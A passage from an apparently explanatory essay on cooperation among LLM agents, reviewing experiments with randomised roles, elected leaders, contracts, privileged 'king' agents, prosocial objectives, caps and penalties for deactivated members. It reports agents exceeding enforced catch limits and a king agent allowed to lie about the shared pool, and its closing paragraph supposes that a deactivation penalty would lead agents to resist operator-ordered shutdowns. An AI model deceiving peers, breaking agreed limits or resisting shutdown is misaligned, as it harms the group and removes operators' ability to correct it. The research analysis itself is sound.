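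In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Giving agents different numbers therefore spreads a group over both servers, whereas showing all nine the same high number could send most of them to B together.

Haiku ignored the numbers until its instructions specified how to use them. When a rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which let the other agents choose, lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of them also chose B.

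The same remedy should reduce redundant sacrifice, although this is an inference. In the earlier example of the stalled server, identical copies may all volunteer or all hold back. If each copy used private random numbers, the expected total would be at most 38.5, because the agents would still choose independently. With a numbered list and a rule that the first agent on it restarts the server, the total would be 46.

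Ezaki and colleagues did not test this, because each of their agents had only its own job and none had to give anything up. The closest support comes from an earlier task of theirs in which the whole group lost if too many or too few agents took part. Agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. Giving agents private random numbers brought the group's losses close to what they would be if the agents chose independently.

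A fixed list also has drawbacks. The same agent takes the loss every time, and if that agent has silently failed, no other agent restarts the server. Rotating the list would solve the first problem, and letting the next agent act after a round without a restart would solve the second.

The instructions need to connect an agent's role to the work. Yuan and colleagues' agents kept colliding even when one was called Leader and the other Follower. The researchers developed a method called Theory of Scene, in which each agent works out from the shared situation whether a target needs one agent or all of them, divides up the targets, and takes the part that matches its role. This raised the success rate to 99.6%, from 71.1% when agents with the same information tried to predict each other's moves. The method works less well if the agents reason differently, because they may divide the targets differently.

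### Leaders and contracts

A leader can also settle who should hold back. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) describes a fishing simulation in which candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still decided privately how much to catch. Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and lasted about 35% longer.

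Some fixed leaders were told to outdo the rest of the group, which lowered the average for fixed leaders. Among groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, those with a fixed leader that valued the group's results had the largest total catch, at 221 units. Groups with elected leaders averaged 179, and leaderless groups 118. Elections therefore mainly protect a group from a bad leader, and a designer who can pick a good leader may not need them.

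The comparison with leaderless groups is also confounded. In eight-agent groups with elections, half the members were candidates with assigned values, many of them generous, while leaderless groups had no such members. Some of the improvement may have come from those candidates' small catches.

Agents can also take too little. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, each could sustainably take about 2.5 units a round. In groups with one candidate of each type, the altruistic candidate took 0.31 units and the competitive one took 6.55. Groups with mostly generous candidates caught 117 units in total, while groups with mostly selfish candidates caught 207. The fishery usually survived in both, which suggests that much of what the altruists gave up did not help the group.

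In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rules that make it in each player's own interest to cooperate. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

| Rule | How it works | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
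| Reputation | Partners change, but players can see a new partner's past actions | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember what happened | 59% |
| Mediation | Players may let a trusted third party act for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments for particular actions | 80% |

Reputation worked worse when agents also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models did not use this extra information well, though it should have helped them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

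Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switched to whichever models scored highest. Without special rules, the models' share of the possible gain fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. Selecting the most successful agents therefore need not favour free-riders if the rules reward cooperation.

Such rules can replace a sacrifice with a trade. If the other four agents in the stalled-server example each pay the volunteer 1 unit, the volunteer ends with 10 units and each of them ends with 9. The payment works only if the volunteer can still use it, so neither contracts nor repetition could compensate an agent for permanent deactivation. Agents that truly share an objective don't need to be paid, but a mediator could still help them by choosing the volunteer.

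### Special rights for one agent

A leader with privileged access to the resource can do a lot of damage. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120. In the basic game, all four had equal rights, and each could take up to $30 per round.

In the other versions, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" still had the $30 limit, while a "king" could take everything that was left. In the last version, the king also announced the size of the pool at the start of each round and could lie about it. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie.

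The main difference between a boss and a king is that only the boss has a cap on what it can take, so comparing them tests the effect of a cap. GPT-5's pool lasted in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king. But GPT-4o-mini failed in every run with a boss despite the cap, and GPT-4o succeeded in every run with a king without one. Each model had only five runs per version, and some models gave the same result every time, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

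The agents had no shared objective. Taking $3 earned an agent 1 unit, while leaving it in the pool earned each of the four agents 0.75 units, a total of 3, so a king aiming to maximise the group's total would have taken nothing. Borah did not test whether a model with that goal would do so. Until someone does, it seems safer not to give a coordinating agent unlimited access to the resource it manages.

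### Who is in the group

Mixing different agents can make overuse worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on six very small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing how many agents it could serve. In the more sophisticated versions, the agents also adapted to their results and formed groups with others that behaved like them.

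The more sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one did when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more than half. With room for only one user, the population that combined different models, learning and group formation overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each tried to use it with a probability of one in seven would overload it in about 26%.

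The cause is largely how group size compares with capacity. Agents tended to settle into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three users are too many for a resource with room for two, but not for one with room for four. In the two-server study, different numbers helped because they produced roughly the split the servers could handle. A designer who adds variety to a group therefore has to check that the resulting split fits the capacity.

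Johnson calculated the simplest population's results as a baseline instead of running models. The calculation assumed that its agents already had the right probability of using the resource, which agents in the other populations lacked. The result therefore suggests that a correct quota can do more good than learning or variety under scarcity, but it doesn't show that simple models handle scarcity better by themselves. The "more sophisticated" populations in this experiment did not use larger models, although Johnson reports that more capable commercial models did worse than less capable ones in a separate test of the same game.

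### Agents that value the group

The rules in a contract can depend only on what can be observed. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that only the agents' own values can make up for this limit. If two situations look the same under a contract but call for different actions, the contract has to treat them alike, so in at least one of them self-interested agents may have no reason to do what is best for the group. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no contract based on the same observations can avoid the resulting loss to the group.

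They model a prosocial agent as one that maximises

*V* = *u* + *λW*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the group's total and *λ* is the weight it gives to that total. A selfish agent has a *λ* of 0. With a high enough *λ*, the action that is best for the group also becomes best for the agent.

To test the argument, they added hidden effort to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players could cooperate or defect with high or low effort, but an enforced contract could be based only on whether they cooperated. Under such contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best joint outcome in only 39% of games, mostly because they put in little effort. Prosocial agents reached it in more than 99% of games, with or without a contract. When effort was not part of the game, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points and could have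 been due to chance.

The same study is one of the more direct tests of whether a shared objective reduces overuse. Groups of five agents fished from a common pond. Prosocial agents had instructions to maximise the group's total catch, and selfish agents had instructions to maximise their own. Going from no prosocial agents to five raised the total catch by about 120 units, made the stock last about four months longer and cut overuse by 31 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make a group of prosocial agents collapse.

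These experiments provide less evidence about self-sacrifice because they were designed so that the best outcome for the group was also fair and best for each individual. No agent had to lose for the others to gain. Prosocial agents can also do harm when the right action depends on how many others take it. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that altruism can worsen congestion in some routing problems.

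They also tested only the extremes, selfish agents and agents that cared solely about the group, along with models that had no instruction either way. A moderate *λ* could act as a brake on sacrifice. From the formula, an agent gives something up when

*λ* × the group's gain > its own loss.

A donor will give up 80 units to gain the group 60 only if *λ* is above 1.33. With a *λ* of 2, it would make that donation but would refuse to give up 80 units for a group gain of 30. An agent that misjudges the gain will make mistakes at any *λ*, and it is unclear how accurately a language model would apply such a weight.

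### Caps, expiry and limits on transfers

In the same pond, agents could agree on catch limits, which the simulation then enforced. Selfish groups with enforced contracts lasted 8.3 months on average, compared with 6.2 without, but they used only 65% of the sustainable amount of fish instead of 84%. They often set limits far too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds.

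A cap on private stocks does not prevent overuse of a common supply. In the energy-reserve simulation, small batteries made large private stocks impossible, yet the agents still drained the shared reserve. A cap can also remove a useful buffer. Under a cap of 200, the agent described earlier, which kept 400 units in case of repeated failures, would run out after two failures in a row instead of four. Its chance of running out straight away would rise from one in sixteen to one in four.

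A common reserve can replace some of the lost protection, since a pooled stock can be smaller than separate ones combined. The treasury that Rehm gave fishing groups at the start worked similarly. Most groups that succeeded with it kept all their members.

Another proposal is to make unused resources expire, which none of the simulations discussed so far tested. Suppose an agent can use a spare unit now to earn 2, or keep it to prevent a loss of 10 if the need arises, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. Over 20 rounds, the chance of needing the unit is 64% and the expected saving is 6.4, so the agent should keep it. If the unit expires after three rounds, the chance falls to 14% and the expected saving to 1.4, so the agent should use it now.

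Expiry discourages agents from saving for rare but serious shortages and may lead them to waste units just before the deadline. Returning expired units to a common pool instead of deleting them would reduce the waste. Agents might also swap units to extend the deadline, unless each unit keeps its original one. Expiry is easier to justify for stored passwords, which agents otherwise have little reason to delete.

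Limits on transfers would address sacrifice more directly. In the Energy Society, an agent could donate its entire balance, and Hansen and colleagues did not test a lower limit. A rule that agents must keep enough for two more rounds might have saved some donors from deactivation. But it would also block useful sacrifices, such as the gift of 90 units out of 100 that raised the group's expected total by 60.

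A minimum reserve for donors would do nothing about gifts to unproductive teammates. To limit those, a designer could allow donations only to agents that have recently earned more than they spent. This rule would probably have stopped most of the gifts in the main experiment, but it could also exclude a capable agent after a run of bad luck. An agent that answers half its questions correctly will fail five in a row about 3% of the time.

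### Counting a lost member

The objective could include a penalty for each deactivated member. With a penalty of 100 units, an agent should refuse to shut down if doing so would gain the group 60 units, but agree if it would gain the group 150. Ideally, the penalty equals what the group loses besides the agent's future earnings, such as the energy needed to start a replacement and the value of any knowledge the agent never wrote down.

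This too is only a proposal. The closest thing in the Energy Society was an instruction to treat staying active as a primary motivation, but it applied to each agent's own operation, not its teammates'. If the penalty is too high, agents will use a lot of energy to revive members that contribute little.

A penalty would also give every agent a reason to resist an operator who wanted to shut one of them down. The designer could exempt shutdowns that the operator orders, but would need to test whether the agents still resist them.
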